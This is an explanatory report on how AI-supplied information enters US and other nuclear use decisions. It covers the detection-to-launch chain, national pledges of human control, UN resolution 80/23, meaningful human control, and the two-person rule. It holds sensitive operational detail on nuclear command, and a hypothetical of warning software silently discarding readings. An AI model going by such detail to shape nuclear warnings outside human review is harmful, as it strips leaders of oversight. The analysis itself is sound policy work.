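# Human control and two-person rules for nuclear use decisions when AI supplies the information

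## How a nuclear use decision is made and where AI supplies information

A nuclear use decision is a national leader's choice to order an attack with nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president makes this choice and needs nobody else's consent, which is known as sole authority. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, dates the written rule to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted it. Warnings reach the president, and orders reach the nuclear forces, through the sensors, networks, software and command posts that the US military calls nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

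Strategic Command, the military command responsible for US nuclear forces, wants more AI in the nuclear command and control system, which already uses some. AI-supplied information is any detection, assessment, summary, forecast or list of options that an AI system produced or filtered before a person saw it. A president could keep complete control of the launch order and still base the decision almost entirely on such information. Anyone who designs a human check therefore needs to know where this information enters the decision process and who can question it at each point.

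### Command and the systems behind it

US doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's authority and direction over nuclear operations, from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the means of exercising that authority. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, calls NC2 the "ways" and NC3 the "means" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. A promise that a human will give the launch order concerns NC2 and does not specify what software may do inside NC3.

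The U.S. nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) system comprises about 250 ground, air and space systems spread across the armed services, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Most of them also support conventional missions, and a far larger number of ordinary military sensors and networks feed into them. Together they must meet the "always/never" requirement described in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), which is that an order from the president must always get through and no weapon may ever go off without one.

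People who write about automation describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle from information to action. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take an action unless a person chooses and authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person watches it and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop it.

These labels fit single actions and can mislead when applied to a whole system. The launch of a US missile has people in the loop. But several steps earlier, a program may discard a radar return as debris with nobody in the loop, and the people who later decide whether to launch will never know the return existed.

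### From detection to launch

Knight-Boyle reconstructed the US decision sequence from public documents and interviews with former officials, including Robert Kehler, who once headed Strategic Command. Much of the detail is secret, and accounts differ on some points, such as whether the first call to the president could be informal.

Preparation for the decision starts long before any alarm. Planners at US Strategic Command turn guidance from the president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff into a set of strike options. Lawyers review the options against the law of armed conflict. The approved set goes into the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president at all times. Planners keep revising the options as targets change, for example when Russia builds or dismantles missile silos.

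When a missile launches, US Space Force infrared satellites detect the heat from its engines almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and send it to Strategic Command, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and NORAD, the US–Canadian aerospace warning organisation in Colorado.

Duty crews at NORAD and Strategic Command assess the signal. If it looks like an attack on the United States, they report it to their commanders and say how confident they are in that first judgment. This attack warning is a report from sensors and their operators that missiles may be on their way. Roughly ten minutes after launch, ground radars may detect the same missiles in mid-flight. Dual phenomenology, the requirement that two physically different kinds of sensor detect an attack before anyone believes it, depends on comparing the radar data with the first signal. But Knight-Boyle writes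 that a president short of time could order a launch before the radar data arrive.

Officials then confer. Kehler described a process in which advisers first try to confirm what is happening and more senior people join step by step. In a massive surprise attack, the head of Strategic Command or the deputy director of operations, who runs the Pentagon command centre, would probably bring in the president immediately. In less urgent cases, the defence secretary or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would join first and ask for the president if necessary. The command centre contacts the White House Military Office, which finds the president and connects a secure line.

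The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the strike options. Other advisers would add their views if the president asked, though some might be unreachable. The president may pick an option from the black book, ask for a new one, or wait for the supposed attack to land before deciding. Planners can design a small new strike fairly quickly, but one that needs hundreds of weapons would take longer, partly because lawyers still have to review it.

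Officials first use the emergency conference to work out what is happening. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the deputy director of operations opens a separate nuclear decision conference to select, authenticate and send an order. This distinction matters when designing checks, because doubts about the warning belong in the emergency conference and become harder to raise once officials are discussing options.

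To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". The code only proves who is speaking. Under the rules in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces, the advisers cannot veto the order and must transmit and implement it. Staff at the Pentagon command centre convert it into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text of about 150 characters that contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the unlocking codes. They could do this within a minute.

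Missile crews on land and on submarines compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. If the codes match, the crew members carry out the launch together. Land-based missiles could launch about two minutes after the order and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall them once launched. By comparing the codes, crews can confirm that the order is genuine, but not that the warning that prompted it was true.

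### Minutes in a surprise attack, weeks in a slow crisis

The decision window is the time between when a leader is told of an attack and the last moment when crews could still carry out an order before impact. Experts estimate that it would be under ten minutes in a surprise attack on the United States. Leaders face this time pressure because they have the option of launch on warning, which means launching in response to an attack warning before any enemy warhead has exploded. US officials use the term "launch under attack", which stresses that sensors have confirmed the attack, but in either case the missiles leave before the first impact.

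Other decisions would come at the end of a long confrontation. Leaders might then have days or weeks to deliberate, as Shanahan points out, and would rely much more on intelligence reports, forecasts of the adversary's behaviour and newly drafted plans. They would have more time to check each item, but a mistaken belief could also become entrenched in that time. A long confrontation can also lead to a decision that must be made quickly. Crews and commanders are more likely to alert the president to an ambiguous launch if the country is already in a crisis, so a wrong assessment from the previous week can change how they interpret a new signal.

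Command arrangements vary among the other nuclear-armed states. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe Russia's system as similar to the American one in scale and age, with a single decision-maker at the top. Russia also inherited Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system for getting a retaliatory order to the missiles if an attack had killed the leadership. China's system is simpler and has little old hardware, which makes it easier to install new technology quickly. In India, a Political Council under the prime minister decides, with support from an Executive Council. Pakistan's National Command Authority is also under its prime minister, but a military body, the Strategic Plans Division, handles nuclear matters in practice. Both countries keep their command hubs close to the political centre, where a single failure could do more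 damage. In Britain, the prime minister has the authority to order nuclear use, and in France the president does.

### Where AI enters the chain

Public evidence about which AI systems are in service is limited. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists gathered 30 officials and experts, who broadly agreed that AI was already used in parts of NC3, mainly in early warning and signals processing. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the federation's record of that meeting, describes this as mostly "classic" AI, software that follows rules written by programmers and is used, for instance, to merge data from several command centres. The participants thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data. They could not say whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

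Shanahan wrote a few months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. This disagreement is partly about definitions, since some people count rule-based software as AI and others consider it ordinary automation. But his statement is hard to reconcile with Strategic Command's March 2025 testimony, which he quotes, unless "directly" refers to the launch decision.

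Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. A track is the path that a computer pieces together from successive sensor readings. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Writing in November 2026, Agahi still discusses what the software could offer if it succeeds, so we can't assume the tool is in use.

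The most detailed public plan is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. The call closed on 24 September 2026. The unit wants software that combines radar and sensor feeds, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software should distinguish objects that fly close together, attribute events to particular actors, and issue alerts with a confidence score. Its output would go to human operators as displays and to other machines as data that can "drive automated command-and-control" processes. Buyers could run it with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, or fully automatically, so the extent of human control would depend on how a command sets it up.

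The call does not mention nuclear command. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as an aid to missile defence, where operators have to ration interceptors. But satellites and radars that serve missile defence also provide warning of nuclear attack, and a fused picture made for missile defence operators could easily reach those who handle nuclear warning.

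Much of the information AI supplies may come from tools that nobody classes as nuclear. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) judged that nuclear applications were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from work such as the cyber defence of NC3. The main effort was going into intelligence analysis, planning and office work, and the military had used such tools in its operations in Iran. *Pentagon Reveals New AI 'Acceleration' Strategy* (Machi, 2026) reported on a strategy, announced in January 2026, that calls for AI in all military functions. Project Maven, an established tool not classed as nuclear, sifts drone and satellite footage. Commanders credit it with much faster targeting, though the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* cautions that many claims for military AI remain untested.

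Shanahan worries most that these tools will shape what nuclear commanders believe without the commanders knowing it. For example, an image-recognition program might overcount the mobile missile launchers leaving a Russian base. An analyst cites the count, another office condenses the analyst's report with a language model, and Strategic Command receives the summary as settled intelligence that Russia is dispersing its forces. Both AI tools are outside NC3, so an inspector who looked only at NC3 would not find them.

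Further uses are under discussion. On ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI*, the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi suggested that AI could recommend strike options during a war or identify targets that other weapons had already destroyed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists eight areas of possible use, from warhead research to message routing. The table lists the uses relevant to the decision by their step in the chain.

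| Step, and who acts | AI-supplied information | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Advance planning: Strategic Command planners and lawyers | Drafts and audits of war plans | Possible use; no public evidence of service |
| Detection and assessment: crews at NORAD and Strategic Command | Rule-based merging of sensor data | In service |
| | Machine learning to sort missile tracks | In development in 2024 |
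| | Fused threat picture with scored alerts | Planned in September 2026; no stated nuclear role |
| | Detection of faulty sensors | Proposal that Agahi describes |
| Conference and briefing: senior officers and advisers | Intelligence and planning products from conventional tools | Tools in service; their influence on nuclear advice is unknown |
| | Decision support inside NC3 | Strategic Command wants it; details secret |
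| Choice: the president | Recommended strike options | Idea that former officials have raised |
| Sending the order: Pentagon command centre | Automated message routing | Possible use; no public evidence of service |
| Launch: missile and submarine crews | None known | |

Because of secrecy, outsiders can only guess whether advanced AI is being integrated into NC3, and their guesses differ. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that integration is under way, and they cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. That work is weak evidence about use decisions, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not staff the warning centres or brief the president. Participants in the 2025 meeting also thought much of NC3 was too outdated to run modern AI soon. Other countries' activities are even harder to establish.

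### Why Strategic Command wants it

In a 2024 speech reported by TechSpot, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, argued for using AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Threats were growing, he said, sensors were producing more data than people could handle, and the networks needed better protection against cyberattack. He said AI could inform commanders faster and give leaders more "decision space". In written testimony to Congress in 2025, he called AI central to modernising NC3 and said it would help collect and process data, share information rapidly with allies and support decisions, while human judgment would remain final.

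The argument about data is the most convincing. Hundreds of systems built in different decades produce the information, and analysts have to combine it while missiles may be in the air. Vaddi made the same point when he said that even a few extra minutes spent combining the reports would matter a great deal. Better sorting could also stop a false alarm before it reaches the president.

The claim that AI gives leaders more time is weaker. Faster processing gives a leader more time only if the officials around that leader do not use up the minutes saved, and participants in the Federation's 2025 meeting feared that rapid AI analysis would instead encourage quicker decisions. A panelist at its 2026 meeting argued that slowness can itself calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels takes time. The 2025 participants also knew of no agreed method for comparing AI with other ways of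 gaining time, such as a change of doctrine. Cotton acknowledged risks in the same 2024 speech, calling for research into cascading errors, unexpected behaviour and the indirect entry of AI into nuclear decisions.

### What makes the information hard to check

Speed is the most obvious obstacle to human review. The Defense Innovation Unit wants data displayed within five seconds of arriving, and preferably within two. An operator can read an alert in that time but cannot examine the evidence for it. If the alert also goes to other machines, they may act on it before the operator finishes reading.

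The planned system has to handle 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute in normal conditions and about five gigabytes a minute in bursts. Even the normal rate, if it were all plain text, would be ten thousand pages or more a minute. No crew can read all the inputs and compare them with the output, so the crew has to check a sample of the inputs, look at other sensors, or trust the result.

The steps in between are harder to deal with than either. A fused picture depends on many small choices about which readings belong to the same object, which to discard as noise, and how much weight to give an old intelligence report. The operator sees only the result. A confidence score of 95 per cent is useful if the software has processed many similar cases, but much less so for a new kind of missile or a deliberate deception. The Unit also wants the software to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities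 of human analysis alone", and a person cannot confirm such patterns by rechecking the same data. The models of weapons performance are meant to update continuously, so the version in use during a crisis may differ from the one that evaluators tested.

As remedies, the call for proposals requires vendors to provide transparent reasoning, a record of where the data came from, and documentation that lets the government evaluate the models and their training data. These would help a duty officer with two minutes much less than an analyst with an afternoon, unless the record is short enough to use and the officer has practised with it. Similarly, the Federation's 2025 participants worried more about outputs that are made for a rapid decision and that nobody can validate first than about outputs that people can validate without time pressure.

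Some of what a checker needs is not in the data. Agahi observes that software may detect a launch reliably and still lack the political and military context that would show whether it is a threat. On the slower route through intelligence reports, once an analyst has pasted a language model's sentence into an assessment, nothing marks it as AI-written. Shanahan wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to assessments behind nuclear options. He also wants studies of these hidden routes to start now, because there may be no time to ask in a real crisis.

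## Deciding what human control must cover

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly backed human control over nuclear weapons or over decisions to use them. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, compiles their statements. It has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

All the statements leave the choice to use nuclear weapons to a person. They differ on whether human control must also cover the work leading up to that choice, where most AI-supplied information enters, and the steps that carry it out. For example, one US pledge could be read to support requiring a human reviewer for a missile-warning filter, while another doesn't address the question.

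### The official wordings

The table gives the key words of each statement in date order. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states, and its members meet every few years to review it. Several governments made their pledges in papers for those meetings.

| Statement | Key words | What a person must control |
|---|---|---|
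| Britain, defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | The weapons, at the political level |
| US, Britain and France, joint NPT paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Critical steps before and after the decision |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" | The same, for decisions to start or end nuclear use |
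| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision, with some standard of quality |
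| China, arms control white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons systems, with people ultimately responsible |
| India, Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| US, NPT report, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" | Informing and executing, "in all cases" |
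| Russia, NPT report, 2026 (machine translation) | "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unspecified |

The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is close to a January 2021 recommendation by a US commission on AI, which asked states to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Such a promise is easy to understand, and two rivals agreed on it. But it rules out only letting a machine decide on nuclear use by itself, which all seven governments already disavow.

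Section 1638 deals with how the president's decisions are carried out. Congress declared it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, and it named three: the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. A positive action is something a person does, such as turning a launch key. A human on the loop would not meet that standard, because a person can watch an automatic launch and let it run without taking any action. In this respect, section 1638 is stricter than a general promise of "human control". It does not mention the warnings or advice on which the president acts.

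The formula that the United States, Britain and France adopted in August 2022 covers more, because "informing" a decision includes detecting missiles, assessing intelligence and preparing options. The *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea uses the same words, and the three governments and Pakistan endorsed it. The US posture review of October 2022 also covered decisions to end nuclear use, so it would apply to an AI-written assessment that the enemy had stopped firing.

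In May 2026 the Trump administration told the other NPT members that it would keep a human in the loop, in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of the 2022 pledge, and the administration may have meant it as one, but the wording differs. The 2022 version requires a person at every critical action, whereas one person somewhere in the process, such as a duty officer who forwards a machine-made assessment, could satisfy the 2026 version. The new version also drops the word "critical", which had given officials a way to exempt a system by calling it minor. Anyone auditing US systems against the pledge would need to ask which reading the Pentagon uses.

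The remaining statements are harder to apply. Russia's describes what it already does, and a "decisive role" for people still allows machines many other roles. China's white paper ties human control to preventing "unauthorized actions", which mainly means weapons going off without an order. India speaks of "decisions" in the plural, so its promise might extend to raising the alert level or moving warheads, but it does not mention information. Pakistan says it supports a principle to which "some states" have committed themselves, and it urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. The NPT's definition of nuclear-weapon states excludes Pakistan, so this is not quite a pledge, though Pakistan's endorsement of the *Blueprint for Action* goes further.

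### Which actions count as critical

The US Defense Department adopted its definition of a human in the loop in 2012 for weapons that attack specific targets, where the action that needs approval is clear. But informing a president involves thousands of small operations, most of which are nothing like firing a weapon.

Rule-based software already merges sensor data for US warning crews, who do not approve each merge. If every merge counts as an action "critical to informing" the president, the United States broke its pledge of human control as soon as it made it. If no merge counts, the pledge may not cover the stage where AI has the most influence. A sensible reading would count some merges and not others, but no government has published one.

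In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that the nuclear-armed states broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions it covers. Some may equate it with a human in the loop, others with a human on the loop. The meaning of "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) also varies. In China, according to Su and colleagues, it refers mainly to software and applications for command and control, while the US definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces. The same promise about NC3 would therefore cover different systems in the two countries.

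One workable test would be to call an action critical if an error in it could change what the leader believes or can choose, and nobody further along could notice the error. Discarding a radar return as debris is critical by this test because nobody further along would see the return. Sorting reports by date is not critical as long as officers can still open all of them. The test would also cover some tools outside NC3, including the image-recognition program that miscounts missile launchers in Shanahan's scenario. Military commands would probably resist the test because it would make the list of critical actions long.

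### The General Assembly's demand and the votes against it

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. Mexico had proposed it (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, and the full Assembly passed it by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions each time. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) lists the nine votes against as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

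The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is not binding. Its first paragraph demands human "control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not they contain AI. This demand covers the whole system, whereas most of the national pledges concern decisions on nuclear use. The second paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this control, to rule out systems that start decisions on nuclear use autonomously, and to tell other countries voluntarily how they do so. The preamble lists the risks that concerned the sponsors, including automation bias, invented outputs, and less time to respond.

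The nuclear-armed states may have found the word "operationalizing" the hardest to accept. Britain, France and the United States had already promised human involvement in every critical action, so the principle in the first paragraph should have been easy for them to support. But to follow the second paragraph, they would have to write down what the principle means in practice.

They gave other reasons. According to Mennesson and Harjani, who analysed the vote for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the three Western governments objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did. Pakistan argued that the text missed AI risks outside NC3 and ignored differences in how countries run these systems and what they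 disclose about them. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the opponents also wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour.

The Western objection has some merit, since AI might help catch false alarms, and some countries without nuclear weapons shared it. At the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it had abstained because the text needed a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted yes but complained that the resolution did not consider what is specific about human control in the nuclear field. Egypt, another supporter, regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in search of agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it.

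Press accounts sometimes attach to this vote a harsher US warning about "a global governance regime" with central control over AI, but the US delegation was explaining its vote on a different resolution, about military AI in general (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The United States had supported an earlier version of that resolution in 2024. The warning still shows how the administration views UN work on the subject. In February 2026, the United States and China also declined to join a declaration that about a third of the countries at a military AI summit accepted (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026).

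Resolution 80/23 put the nuclear question on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had to give that session's disarmament committee a factual summary of informal talks in Geneva on military AI. Governments can use the agenda item to debate the question and propose a new text, but it does not oblige the nuclear-armed states to publish the policies that the Assembly asked for.

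### The Trump–Xi understanding and the ban-treaty appeal

When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that he and Trump agreed during the visit to set up a channel on AI safety. They met again in Shenzhen in November, and what they agreed there about military AI is known mainly from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary.

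Bessent described the understanding on CNBC on 20 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said humans should always be involved in any military decisions that "SI makes" (SI is short for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI). He also phrased it as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

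Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear strike would surely be a major military operation. The understanding is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it includes conventional attacks, but it is weaker on nuclear use because "involved" is a lower standard than "control". In Bessent's first sentence, the machine makes the decision and a person takes part. It would be unwise to rely too heavily on wording from a television interview, and Xi's government may describe the deal differently. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the deal will work.

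On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference by appealing to the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The appeal commits none of those nine states, which all boycotted the meeting. The parties warned about AI in "early warning systems" as well as in command and control, according to the Associated Press' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). None of the national pledges in the table mentions early warning by name, though it is where software can most easily mislead a leader who has only minutes to decide.

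### What would make human control meaningful

A leader may make the final decision without really controlling it. Meaningful human control means that the person has the information, time, understanding and power to refuse, and does more than give formal approval. The idea comes from the debate about autonomous conventional weapons, and two accounts of it are useful for nuclear decisions.

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against weapons that harm civilians, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013 with *Killer Robots*, a paper on British policy. British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that the promise meant little until the government explained what it counted as control, since in some sense a person controls any machine they switch on. It proposed a legal duty to keep every individual attack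 under meaningful human control. In a memorandum for diplomats later that year, it named three elements of such control. The operator must have adequate information, including why the system suggested a particular target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

The US president meets the second element by reading out the authentication code, and sole authority makes it fairly clear who is accountable. The information element is harder to meet, because the president may know little about why a program classified heat signals as missiles, and may not even know that a program did so.

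The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the idea a theoretical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. They turned this into two conditions for a system of people and machines.

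The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose that planners regard a single unexplained launch as a reason to wait. A warning system that tracks this reason would respond differently to one missile, to two hundred missiles, and to an object that turns out to be a research rocket. A system that raised the same alarm in all three cases would fail the condition, even if a general approved each alarm.

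The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also recognise that others can rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. In a nuclear warning system, these two kinds of awareness could easily belong to different people. A contractor's engineer may understand the software but never think of herself as answerable for a war, while the president may accept responsibility but know nothing about the software. A command could combine the two by naming an officer who has to learn the system's limits, certify it for use and answer for its failures.

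On this theory, having a person in the loop is not enough for meaningful control, and it is not always necessary. That helps with the problem of critical actions, because nobody has to approve every merge of sensor data if the software reliably tracks what its users care about and a qualified person answers for it. But someone has to show that the software does track those things. This is hard because real nuclear attacks and crises are too rare to provide many examples, and RSIS points out that there are few data or benchmarks for judging AI models in this setting.

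Both accounts also need to be adapted to the chain of command. Article 36 had in mind an operator who can judge a target. Launch crews check only the order, and if every crew demanded the evidence behind it, the arsenal could no longer meet the "always" half of the always/never requirement. So people in different roles need different kinds of control. Warning crews need the means to question the data, advisers need the standing to question the assessment, and the president needs the time and the practical freedom to say no.

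### Russia's objection to the term

In its written reply to the General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on military AI, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI and said the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the use of force. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because the term has no clear definition in international law. It made the same complaint about "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and about requirements such as predictability and explainability.

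Russia is right that "meaningful human control" has no settled meaning. Su and colleagues report limited clarity about the term and about plainer related terms, including "human control". If a treaty used the phrase without defining it, each government could declare its own system compliant. The same objection applies to Russia's own statement that human judgement plays a "decisive role".

International law also contains many terms whose meaning governments worked out through use. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions in an attack and avoid "excessive" harm to civilians, and lawyers apply both rules without a numerical threshold. Article 36 likewise offered its phrase for states to define through negotiation, and negotiators on autonomous weapons have been trying to do so. Their draft rules call for appropriate human judgement and control, and Article 36's *UK stays mute as France,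 Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that 42 countries considered the draft ready for formal negotiation. Agreeing on definitions does not guarantee strong rules, however. In September 2026 governments reached a preliminary agreement on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, but *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026) reports that it diluted the provisions on control.

The dispute over the label matters less to someone designing a human check than to a treaty lawyer. The designer can specify which data the officer sees, how many minutes the officer has, what training the officer has passed, and what happens to the process if the officer says no. An inspector can examine each of these whatever governments decide to call them.

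### One decision measured against the pledges

Suppose infrared satellites detect several sources of heat on a rival's territory during a crisis. An AI system merges the readings, discards some as noise, and shows the warning crew twelve missiles heading for the United States, with a confidence level of 94 per cent. The discarded readings would have suggested a much smaller launch, but the crew cannot see them and reports an attack. The system then drafts three strike options. A general reads them to the president, who has six minutes left to decide and picks the second. Staff send the order, and launch crews carry it out.

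The table shows how each wording applies to the four steps. "Not covered" means the wording does not apply to that step, so a government could truthfully say it had kept its word however it handled the step.

| Wording | AI filters the warnings | AI drafts the options | President picks one | Staff and crews carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi 2024; India 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Kept | Not covered |
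| Section 1638 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Kept |
| Britain, June 2022; China 2025; Trump–Xi 2026, as Bessent described it | Not covered | Not covered | Kept | Kept |
| Joint paper and US posture review, 2022 | Broken, if discarding readings is "critical" | Arguable | Kept | Kept |
| US report, 2026 | Arguable | Arguable | Kept | Kept |
| Russia 2026 | Arguable | Arguable | Kept | Kept |
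| UN resolution 80/23 | Broken, because nobody can oversee the discards | Arguable | Kept | Kept |
| Pakistan's "meaningful human control" | Not covered directly | Not covered directly | Broken | Not covered |

No human was in the loop when the system discarded readings, because nobody chose or authorised that action. A US official might answer that a trained crew assessed the warning, so a person was in the loop for every critical action, but the crew could judge only the readings that were left. It is less clear whether a human was in control of drafting the options. The general had some control, since he or she could have held an option back, but nobody had time to check how the system arrived at the three options.

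The president's choice also fails the standard of meaningful human control. The president did not know about the discarded readings or the software's part in producing the options, and had no time to ask. All three options were attacks, and nobody presented waiting for more evidence as a choice, though a president is free to wait. A later section describes experiments on how far people defer to such a list.

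Some changes would bring the example within the broader pledges. The display could show the crew what the software had discarded and let them restore it. Planners could vet each option before it reached the general, and the list of options could include waiting. An official could tell the president which parts came from AI. The United States could then reasonably claim to have kept its 2022 promise. Whether the president had meaningful control would still depend on what the crew could do with the restored readings in six minutes. Unlike most strike options, which planners can check months in advance, a warning can't be checked until the sensors have produced it.

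## Requiring two people, at the weapons and at the top

Governments have mostly left "human control" undefined, but the US military has defined one human check in detail. The two-person rule requires two qualified people to be present for any action on a nuclear weapon or launch order, each able to spot a wrong act by the other. Official texts call it the "two-person concept", and older ones call it the "two-man rule". It covers technicians, guards, missile officers and submarine crews, but not the president, who may order a nuclear attack alone.

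### Who counts as a second person

Nuclear surety is the military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. The U.S. Air Force's general instruction on surety (2020) requires each member of a two-person team to be certified as reliable, know the surety rules for the task, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, have completed surety training, and be assigned to that task.

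The ability to detect a wrong act matters most. A guard who watches a technician open a missile but could not tell a correct repair from sabotage does not count as the second person. An older Department of Energy order for work on nuclear explosives also asks for two people with technical knowledge who are both in a position to notice a mistake. A team member who sees one must step in at once and then report it.

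A "no-lone zone" is an area where a lone person could reach a weapon or a critical component, such as a device that holds launch codes. A violation occurs as soon as one person there has had the chance to tamper, even if that person touched nothing. The guard at the entrance cannot serve as the second person for someone inside. An unqualified visitor needs two escorts who could recognise a wrong act. The exceptions are narrow. Someone may use a lavatory inside the zone alone if it gives no access to the weapon. A team may depart from the two-person rule in an emergency that threatens people or the weapon, but a war exercise does not count as an emergency. When no team is watching components in storage, the Air Force can secure them with two locks and make sure that no individual can open both.

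The stated purpose of the two-person rule has become more modest. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) aimed to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act. The 2020 instruction aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The procedures barely changed, but the newer wording is more accurate because a second person can be distracted or complicit.

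Screening is supposed to make both less likely. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a certifying official reviews each candidate's background investigation, medical evaluation and personnel file, and interviews the candidate in person. Everyone takes drug tests, and investigators repeat the background check every five years. People in command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations. Everyone in the program must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's, and the official can suspend the person concerned while looking into it. Someone whose investigation is unfinished may receive an interim certificate, but two people with interim certificates may not form a team.

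The reliability criteria include emotional stability, sound judgment and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". They apply to Defense Department staff and contractors, including technicians who service warheads, but not to the president.

### Missile crews, submarines and aircraft

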